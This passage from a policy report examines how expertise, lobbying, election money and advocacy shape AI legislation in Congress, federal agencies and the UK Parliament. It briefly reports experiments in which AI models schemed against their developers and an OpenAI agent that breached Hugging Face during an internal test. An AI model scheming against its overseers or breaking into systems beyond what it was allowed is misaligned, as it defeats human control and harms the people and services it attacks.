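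Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the better response is to write fewer laws about specific technologies. Dickinson argues that lawmakers and agencies can't gather the detailed knowledge such laws require, that large technology companies will end up shaping them, and that courts can handle most harms with general rules on negligence, fraud and contracts. Judges would also need technical help, but each side in a lawsuit can bring an expert and has a strong reason to expose the other's mistakes, which is close to what Krishna and Morgan's theory recommends. The drawback is that courts mostly act after someone has been hurt.

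### Research that only one party cites

Lawmakers who can't judge research for themselves seldom rely on the same research as their opponents. Furnas and colleagues matched committee reports, hearings and think tank publications to the scientific papers they cited, and found that only about 5 to 6 percent of the papers were cited by both Republicans and Democrats, or by think tanks on both the left and the right.

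That figure exaggerates the divide, because many papers had only one citation and so couldn't have been cited by both sides. Even if party made no difference, the overlap would have been only 12 to 13 percent. But the divide is still large among papers with at least two citations. For committees, 31.1 percent of these papers were cited under both parties' control, compared with an expected 58.7 percent. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5 and 50.6 percent.

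Different priorities explain some of the gap. Furnas and colleagues compare two think tank papers on the minimum wage, one from the left and one from the right. Together the papers cite 62 studies, but only one study appears in both. The left-leaning paper focuses mostly on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning paper on who loses a job. Both questions are reasonable, but a lawmaker who read only one of the papers would have missed half of the subject and might not have known it.

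Trust in scientists also differs by party. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional aides, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 44.1 percent completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 9.9 percent of Republicans. A scientist's credentials may therefore help a claim in some offices but do little in others, where it might need a trusted messenger.

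Technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the parties cite different research. Northwestern's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* describes a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, which put the overlap in the parties' citations at 6.7 percent. Shared citations were more common in economics and health care, and notably absent in climate governance and on race and gender. Research on tax policy is hardly easier to follow than research on climate, but the parties fight over it differently. Both parties might therefore use the same research on a new technical subject if they haven't yet taken sides on it. But the papers both sides cited tended to be famous ones that had helped define their fields, and a new subject has few of those.

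## Who supplies knowledge and contacts in AI policy?

In 2025, more than a quarter of the lobbyists registered in Washington worked on AI. The watchdog group Public Citizen counted 3,570 AI lobbyists, up 168 percent since 2022, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55 and the tax software company Intuit 51.

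Intuit's place on the list suggests that the count includes many people who mostly work on other issues. A lobbyist who mentions AI once in a long filing about taxes counts as much as one who works only on AI. Moore's article also gives a total of 6,110, which would be about 45 percent of all registered lobbyists, but this figure may count the same person once for each client.

AI's share of lobbying spending looks much smaller. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million, or about 2.5 percent of all federal lobbying spending. That figure seems to cover hired firms but not companies' own staff, so the real share is probably higher.

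### What the companies spend

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. But Meta's spending was up only slightly from $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

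These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million that quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. POGO's growth figures imply that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million, which leaves roughly $3 million for Nvidia. Nvidia, a chipmaker, was therefore the biggest spender of the three, and it may care more about where it can sell chips than about how developers test their models.

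Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. They worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. In June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline. Some of the lobbying was presumably meant to resolve this problem with the department, which probably depends more on reaching the right official quickly than shaping a bill does.

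### Election money on both sides

The 2026 elections don't support the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," which POGO quotes from Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action.

Most of the AI money in those elections went through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing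 from Anthropic.

Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the second network, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Leading the Future had publicized funds of $125 million in February. By late June, groups that favour safety regulation had spent nearly $28 million on races, compared with $22 million by their opponents, according to figures compiled by the AI news site Transformer and reported by Fortune (2026).

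Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry. The total includes money from Anthropic, so not all of it was spent against regulation. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First network another $1 million.

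Neither network gained much from its spending. Their biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Stan puts all AI super PAC spending for the cycle at $79 million across 68 seats.

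This spending conveyed very little expertise. Moore found that the early ads from Leading the Future's affiliates mostly didn't mention AI, so they can't have taught voters or candidates much about it. Much of the later spending couldn't have changed who won. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge's sources think the backers were avoiding a public that had turned against AI. Helping a candidate who is going to win anyway is also a cheap way to earn the gratitude of a member of Congress. The CREDO experiment gives some reason to think that donors get to meet more senior people, though it tested the mention of personal donations, not super PAC ads.

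The pro-regulation side also has a disclosure problem. Public First Action passes money to three super PACs but, as a nonprofit, doesn't have to name its donors. When Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* examined the group, its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had barred the use of its money on federal elections. Lawmakers can't easily allow for the bias of a safety campaign or an industry front group if they don't know who is paying for it.

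### Former aides for hire

Disclosure filings list a lobbyist's past government jobs but not their technical training, so they reveal contacts much better than expertise. Hiring looks similar on both sides in the filings below, though these few don't cover the whole field.

Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) for OpenAI took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. One of the two lobbyists it names, Jonathan Hiler, had been director of legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence and legislative director for Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans. The filing describes the work only as "general issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment." OpenAI employs many people who understand AI research, so it was probably not short of technical advice. Its choice of firm fits the evidence that lobbyists with ties to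 the party in power become more valuable.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group worried about catastrophic risks, also hired former aides. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists an outside team that included a former legal fellow with the Senate Democrats' steering committee, a former chief of staff to two House Republicans and a former senior staff member of a rules committee. ProPublica also lists a separate registration for a lobbyist with no past government post, who was to support legislation mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The group may have hired a firm for its contacts and supplied the subject knowledge itself, as companies often seem to do. But a blank space under "covered positions" only means that a lobbyist never held a senior government job, so it isn't evidence of technical expertise.

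Public First Action has contacts at a higher level. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, heads the group (CNBC, 2026).

Some people in the AI safety community say that lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a safety research group, in 2024. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* lists the law firm Akin Gump as lobbying for OpenAI on AI legislation, but the entry for the Action Fund is for in-house lobbying and mentions only monitoring congressional proposals and the government's AI Safety Institute. The claim that they shared a firm is therefore unconfirmed. Sharing one wouldn't be very surprising, since lobbying firms have many clients, and it wouldn't show that the two clients wanted the same thing.

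Academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their meetings as education about a fast-moving technology. If so, expertise helps lobbyists get meetings as well as giving them something to discuss there.

### What commenters put in writing

Tran and colleagues studied who supplies evidence to federal agencies by collecting comments on 40 AI-related dockets, the public files in which an agency gathers responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. Of the 13,698 comments, they kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments.

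An AI model then extracted the citations. In comments that people had also labelled by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, and about 80 percent of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. The table converts the study's ratios into the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

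| Commenter | Expected citations | Sources cited more than by businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | None |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | Legal sources, government documents and websites |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | Research and government documents |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | All four types |
| Universities | 9.6 | Research |

The differences among the last four groups could be due to chance, but the gap between them and businesses is clear. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience while their associations make the legal case.

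Citing one's own work was common among all types of organisation. More than half of the organisations did it at least once, and 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. Of the research that universities cited, 40 percent was their own, compared with about 16 percent for businesses. This contradicts the discussion by Tran and colleagues, who say that businesses most often refer to their own research. Preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, made up 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 42 percent of all the research cited in the comments. The figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations.

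These results count against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical sources. But citations are a poor measure of expertise. Suppose the developer in the incident-reporting example writes that its staff provoked 4,000 harmless failures last month and explains how the draft definition would cover them. That comment may have no citations and still be the most useful one the agency gets. A professor's comment could cite ten papers and miss the problem because nobody has published on it. The study also removed appended reports, where a company might put its data.

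Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before a policymaker, because these groups cite many kinds of sources. The evidence doesn't support that. The researchers didn't record which policies the comments favoured, and a group can cite twenty varied sources in support of one answer. They also couldn't tell whether any citation influenced a regulator, and many of the dockets hadn't led to a rule.

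### Witnesses and senators

Technical people also testify directly before Congress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach read the transcripts for assumptions that recurred among witnesses and senators.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and says at one point that industry supplied ten of sixteen, but the paper lists 21 witnesses. Eight represented technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another five had present or past ties to the industry, but they included some of its best-known critics, such as Gary Marcus, Margaret Mitchell and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders. The rest were mostly academics and people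 from the news media. No witness represented a labour union or a consumer group. Industry was the largest group, but whether it dominated depends a lot on how one counts critics who used to work there.

Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses", including curing cancer, without that warning.
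- AI's development is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
- American AI carries American values. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

Leach argues that senators took these ideas from industry representatives, but the order of events makes this doubtful for two of the examples. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, and the executive Leach quotes at greatest length on Chinese regulation didn't appear until the fifth. The senators could have picked up the ideas in earlier meetings with companies, but they could equally have got them from newspapers or already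 believed them. To show that testimony changed a senator's mind, a researcher would need to know what the senator thought beforehand.

The change in the claim about cancer is better evidence that technical claims get distorted when non-experts repeat them. Even when an expert is careful to say what a system can't do yet, a listener may remember only what it might do. A warning could easily lose its caveats in the same way.

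The hearings also show that expertise and access together may not be enough. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's most prominent AI researchers, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Both testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal knew that experts had asked for a pause, but said there, "I don't think it's going to happen." In Blumenthal's account, the obstacle was a "gold rush" among developers, which more knowledge of AI wouldn't have removed.

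### Specialists on somebody else's payroll

Fellowships give government offices technical help that lasts longer than a hearing. An outside organisation typically pays a specialist to work in a congressional office or an agency for about a year. The office then has someone who can read a technical memo, and the fellow gains colleagues and contacts in government.

Who pays for AI policy expertise became a public dispute in October 2023, when Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation had also given money to OpenAI and to research on extreme risks from AI. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress toward speculative dangers and rules that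 favored the leading developers. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and didn't direct its fellows' work, and Open Philanthropy said government was short of technical talent.

Both the criticism and the reply could be true. A funder that never gives instructions can still influence an office by supporting people who already share its concerns. That is a reason to ask how a programme selects its fellows, but it doesn't show that any fellow changed a bill.

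The same test applies to industry. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Congress still doesn't pay for enough technical staff of its own, and the people most willing to pay for them tend to care how AI policy turns out.

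### Who has both

The big AI developers have technical knowledge and contacts, and can buy more of either. Safety groups have some of both, but far fewer lobbyists. They can hire former aides, call on eminent scientists and, through Public First, spend heavily on elections. Universities have the research but show little sign of lobbying on AI, and rely more on being invited. Trade associations have large lobbying teams and seem to know the law better than the science. Hired lobbying firms mostly supply contacts and knowledge of the policy process.

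A safety group with enough money could close much of the gap in contacts within a few months by hiring the right firm. Some of the gap in expertise would remain, because developers know things about their own systems that outsiders can't look up. The counsel working on the incident-reporting bill could find a professor who understands AI testing, but the professor wouldn't have the developer's test logs.

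## Do lawmakers respond to AI safety arguments or to the people who make them?

An AI safety argument is a case for policy based on the risk of severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Campaigners have made these arguments to hundreds of lawmakers, usually with the names of famous scientists attached, so when a lawmaker agrees, it is hard to tell whether the argument or the names persuaded them.

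### Stories and fact sheets

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this question. Working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI.

Each legislator got one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

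Legislators who received a story engaged about 30 percent more than those who received the control email, and expert information worked about as well as stories. Legislators were as interested in AI's social and ethical effects as in its economic and geopolitical ones, whatever their party. They engaged more overall if their legislature had more staff and resources, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI.

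The 30 percent is a relative increase. If 10 in 100 legislators had engaged with the control email, 13 in 100 would have engaged with the others. The control email also gave legislators less to click on, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer, and it suggests that expert information has no special advantage in getting a legislator's attention, even on a technical subject.

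But the experiment measured only attention. A legislator might click on a fact sheet and disagree with all of it, and nobody tracked later votes. Every email came from the same think tank, so the results can't show whether legislators would have responded differently to a developer or a famous scientist. Schiff and Schiff's examples also aren't AI safety arguments in the sense used here. They ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT came out, when few state legislators would have heard anyone argue that AI could cause human extinction.

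### A campaign that started without contacts

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has argued directly to lawmakers since late 2024 that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It started in the UK with no contacts in Parliament, so its campaign is a rough test of how much lawmakers respond to the argument when the people making it have no connections.

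In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls getting her first meetings by emailing parliamentarians she didn't know. She started with those who had shown an interest in AI, found this too slow, and then wrote to everyone. She followed up relentlessly and ended each meeting by asking for the name of a colleague who might be interested. Many parliamentarians accepted a 45-minute briefing because they had nobody to research AI for them. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Between 80 and 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

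The briefings relied on both the argument and the people who endorsed it. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because "I lack the authority or perceived credibility to make this case convincingly". She opens with a one-sentence statement from 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She then gives the parliamentarian the list of signatories to read, which includes the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies.

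She then explains that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming each ability, so they don't fully understand how the systems work. She describes experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers, and points out that bridges, medicines and aircraft have to meet safety standards before anyone uses them. She also brings press clippings and a poll in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

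Lawmakers who agree are asked to sign a statement, but its wording makes a signature hard to interpret. The first sentence only reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called extinction from AI a priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The second says that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, and the third that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The last calls on the UK to deliver on its promise to regulate the most powerful systems, and a member of the governing party could sign mainly for that reason. Still, lawmakers did sign, even though staffers and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

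### How many signed, and who counted

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest assessment of the campaign. Both disclose that they belong to a community ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and that about three staff did the work. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

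Outsiders can check some of this. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* publicly names supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. A parliamentarian with a bill on superintelligence also wrote in PoliticsHome about joining the coalition. Press coverage adds less than it seems to. For example, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) attributed the announcement that the campaign had passed 100 supporters to the group coordinating it.

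ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100" members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but by lgonza's count, only 18 of the people it had met in about nine months were members.

The success rate comes entirely from ControlAI's own data. In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate at 48.5 percent, excluding lawmakers who supported the campaign before the meeting. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are not typical, so this rate can't be applied to all lawmakers.

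Suppose 100 out of 1,000 lawmakers already worry about AI and would sign if asked. Half of those 100 accept a meeting, as do 5 percent of the other 900, so the group meets 95 lawmakers. If only the 50 worried ones sign, the group has a success rate of 53 percent without having changed anyone's mind. Leaving out previous supporters doesn't solve the problem, because lawmakers can be worried before they have signed anything. The group would still have achieved something by getting them to express their existing worries publicly, but it wouldn't have persuaded them to worry.

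Some signatories may not have needed a briefing. A success rate of 48.5 percent in about 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, which leaves more than 45 from people who signed by email or before they met anyone. García Martínez offers a possible explanation in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, but after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once they saw people they trusted on the list.

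The early signatures are therefore better evidence than the later ones that lawmakers respond to the argument itself. The first supporters listened to strangers and took a risk that few colleagues had taken, although they too had seen the list of scientists. By the time the hundredth supporter signed, ControlAI had built the connections it had lacked at the start.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. That is fair for a small team with an unfamiliar cause, but the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI had fewer than 50 in 16 months. The referendum campaign also had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and majority public support before it began, so the comparison doesn't reveal much about whose arguments were better.

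### What the signatures led to

ControlAI takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords. Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, also credits it with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where several witnesses came from ControlAI or allied organisations. The debates and hearings took place, but nobody can say how many would have happened without the group.

In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from several parties co-sponsored it. Sobel already supported the campaign, so ControlAI's help looks more like Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy than like persuasion.

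Sobel went further in September with a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said it would not, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short case for a new law. Bills that start this way rarely pass, especially when the government opposes them.

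Ministers, who could have changed the government's policy, heard mostly from the AI industry and its supporters. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and these groups, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, and the disclosures omit informal contact and meetings with special advisers. Still, they suggest that an unknown organisation can meet ordinary members of Parliament fairly easily but has much more difficulty meeting ministers.

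### A safety group that closed

The Center for AI Policy, the Washington advocacy group that had hired former congressional aides, ran out of money and closed in 2025. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. The group argued openly that AI could be catastrophic and wanted to require developers of the most powerful systems to get a licence.

A former employee says that three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to draft bills. One edit gave more powers to a safety office, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. If that account is right, the edits came closer to changing policy than a signature on a statement does. But most bills never become law, and the former employee concedes that nobody really knows how much the group achieved.

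People close to the group disagree about why its funding dried up. Some blame the group for hiring too quickly, ending up short of technical expertise, and losing two founding members after disagreements about its direction. Others blame the funders, who worried that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue or use up the time officials would give to better advocates. Some of the group's defenders also think funders prefer research because many are former researchers. The group's director estimated that American AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate.

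All of these probably played some part. None of them shows that lawmakers rejected the group's arguments, since its donors were the ones who stopped paying. Contacts may still be useful, even though the group that paid for them closed and the one that started without them grew.

García Martínez quotes a Washington advocate who met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. An advocate needs no special standing to point out a gap like that, because an aide can check it the same afternoon. Standing may matter more when an advocate forecasts human extinction, which an aide can't check so easily.

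### Is a good argument only the entry requirement?

Some people in AI policy think that lawmakers in Washington need to hear a good argument, but that it matters more whether they already trust the person making it. On this view, lawmakers hear so many exaggerated claims that they won't act on a new one until people they trust confirm it. They then consider whether supporting it would lose them allies or lead dozens of lobbyists to contact them.

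One widely shared version of this claim comes from a student who had spoken with some congressional staff, not from a veteran lobbyist. It fits Furnas's finding that ideological aides put almost no trust in think tanks from the other side. It fits less well with ControlAI's early results in Britain, although signing a statement is much less politically risky for a lawmaker than voting against a party leader or a large employer.

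In 2026, the head of a European think tank argued instead that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Governments have not yet required even fairly simple precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, so another research paper on precautions would do little good. Many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. By this account, about 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed this danger or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023, and advocates should hold many more meetings.

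The think tank would gain if donors accepted this argument, as its head acknowledges. Critics reply that plenty of officials have heard the case and rejected it. If they are right, more meetings will inform officials who don't know the case but won't persuade those who disagree with it. García Martínez's experience suggests that many officials still knew little about it, at least in Britain in 2025.

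The proposed remedy is for officials to hear the same message repeatedly from several independent sources. Repetition could well make AI a higher priority for officials, but it adds little evidence that the danger is real unless the groups have investigated it separately. A coordinated campaign makes it harder for officials to tell whether they have.

### Scientists and insiders

Campaigners rely on famous scientists because lawmakers can't check the argument themselves. This is reasonable, provided the scientist's expertise matches the claim. Hinton and Bengio know a great deal about how AI systems learn and why developers struggle to predict them. Their scientific record is less of a guide to whether companies and governments would stop a dangerous system in time, because that depends partly on how institutions behave.

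Company executives know more about their own systems, but their motives are harder to read. When the head of a company warns that its product could be catastrophic, the warning seems to go against the company's interest, which is a reason for lawmakers to take it seriously. But some of the parliamentarians García Martínez met suspected that executives were exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

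Giving up money to warn about a danger is good evidence that a person believes the warning, because few people would give up so much to repeat something they thought was false. But a sincere person can still be wrong, and someone who has resigned over a danger may find it hard to change their mind later.

Insiders are most useful when they report what happened inside a company. If a former employee says the company skipped a safety test, an investigator can ask for the records. A forecast from the same person, such as a 20 percent chance of extinction, gives a lawmaker little more to go on. Insiders often make both kinds of statement in the same interview, and a listener may wrongly give the forecast as much credibility as the factual report.

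We have very little evidence about how much these messengers change what lawmakers do. International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) put the 70 lawmakers' appeal and an Anthropic insider's warning of extinction in the same headline, but the lawmakers' campaign was already well under way. Scientists have clearly influenced what some politicians say. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, cited a report led by Bengio and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", but the government still declined to back a ban the following year. In Washington, Bengio and Stuart Russell testified in person at the Senate hearings, and a sympathetic chairman still thought a pause wasn't going to happen.

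### Ted Lieu in 2024 and 2026

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, is often cited as an example of what industry lobbying can do. In 2023, Lieu said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began.

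By 2024, Lieu was co-chairing the House's AI task force and sounded much more doubtful. He told Politico that being scared of advanced models was not enough to justify a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Politico connected this change, and similar ones among his colleagues, to a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. The companies argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than a danger and that strict rules would help China.

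Politico's report doesn't establish that lobbyists changed Lieu's mind, though the timing fits. He might have learned more from his work on the task force, or noticed that writing a law requires more detail than expressing a fear. A one-sentence statement about extinction doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill. His question was also a good one, whoever prompted it, because advocates make a better argument when they specify the harm.

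Lieu has since moved back toward regulation. On 23 July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which he said was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In November, Lieu called it "a common sense idea that should be put into law" and said Congress could pass it before the end of the year. House Democrats elected him caucus chair the same month. He is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

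An obvious explanation is that Lieu got the answer to his question from events. He introduced the act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company's admission of such a breach is much stronger evidence than an advocate's prediction of one.

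Lieu and Moran were probably already working on the bill when the Hugging Face breach gave them a good moment to introduce it. Two days is very little time to write a bill with revenue thresholds, reporting deadlines and a scale of penalties. The bill also might not have applied to the breach, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

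Safety groups may have helped too. Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters. But supporting a finished bill doesn't prove they influenced it, and crediting these groups for Lieu's position in 2026 should require the same standard of evidence as blaming IBM for his position in 2024.

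Other lawmakers also responded to the breach. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about it, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Both had already criticised AI companies. An incident like this may do more to give people who are already worried something specific to act on than to persuade sceptics, but someone still has to explain to them what happened and why it matters.

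### The missing experiment

Researchers could separate the argument's effect from the messenger's by extending the memo experiment suggested earlier, in which randomly chosen offices get the same text from different senders. The text would be an AI safety brief, and the senders would include a developer, a safety group, a prominent scientist and a former company employee. The researchers would then track what each office did about a real bill.

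Researchers would also need to vary the argument. Half of the offices could get a brief that includes safety test results, and the other half the same recommendation without them. If the evidence matters, offices that saw the results should be more likely to act, whoever sent the brief. Identical text should do better from some senders than from others if the messenger matters. The effect of the evidence could also depend on the sender. For example, a scientist's brief might work equally well with or without the test results, while a safety group's brief might work only with them. That would suggest that lawmakers were treating the scientist's name as a substitute for evidence.

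Such an experiment would be difficult to run without deception. The senders would have to be real and willing to sign the same text, so a developer and a safety group would first need to find something they agreed on. Agreement would be easier on a narrow subject, such as how to define a safety incident, than on the risk of extinction, but the results might not apply to the more contentious subject.

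Congress is also rather small for this experiment. With only two senders, each could write to about 267 of the 535 offices of voting members. If 10 percent of the offices that heard from one sender backed the bill, and 20 percent of those that heard from the other did, the experiment would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the percentages were 10 and 15, the chance would be only about 42 percent. An experiment with four senders and two versions of the brief would need far more offices. The state legislatures together have enough members, but they would be voting on different bills.

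Legislators also copy one another, as Zelizer found, so an office that received nothing might follow one that had heard from the scientist. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning the same sender to a whole state's legislature, but they would then have far fewer groups to compare. Votes wouldn't show any influence on the bill's wording, so researchers should also save every draft and check whether proposals from the brief appear in later drafts, and whether the offices that added them had received the brief.

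## Why did California's first frontier AI safety bill fail and its second pass?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, on 29 September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The bills dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and covered much the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models acting without human control.

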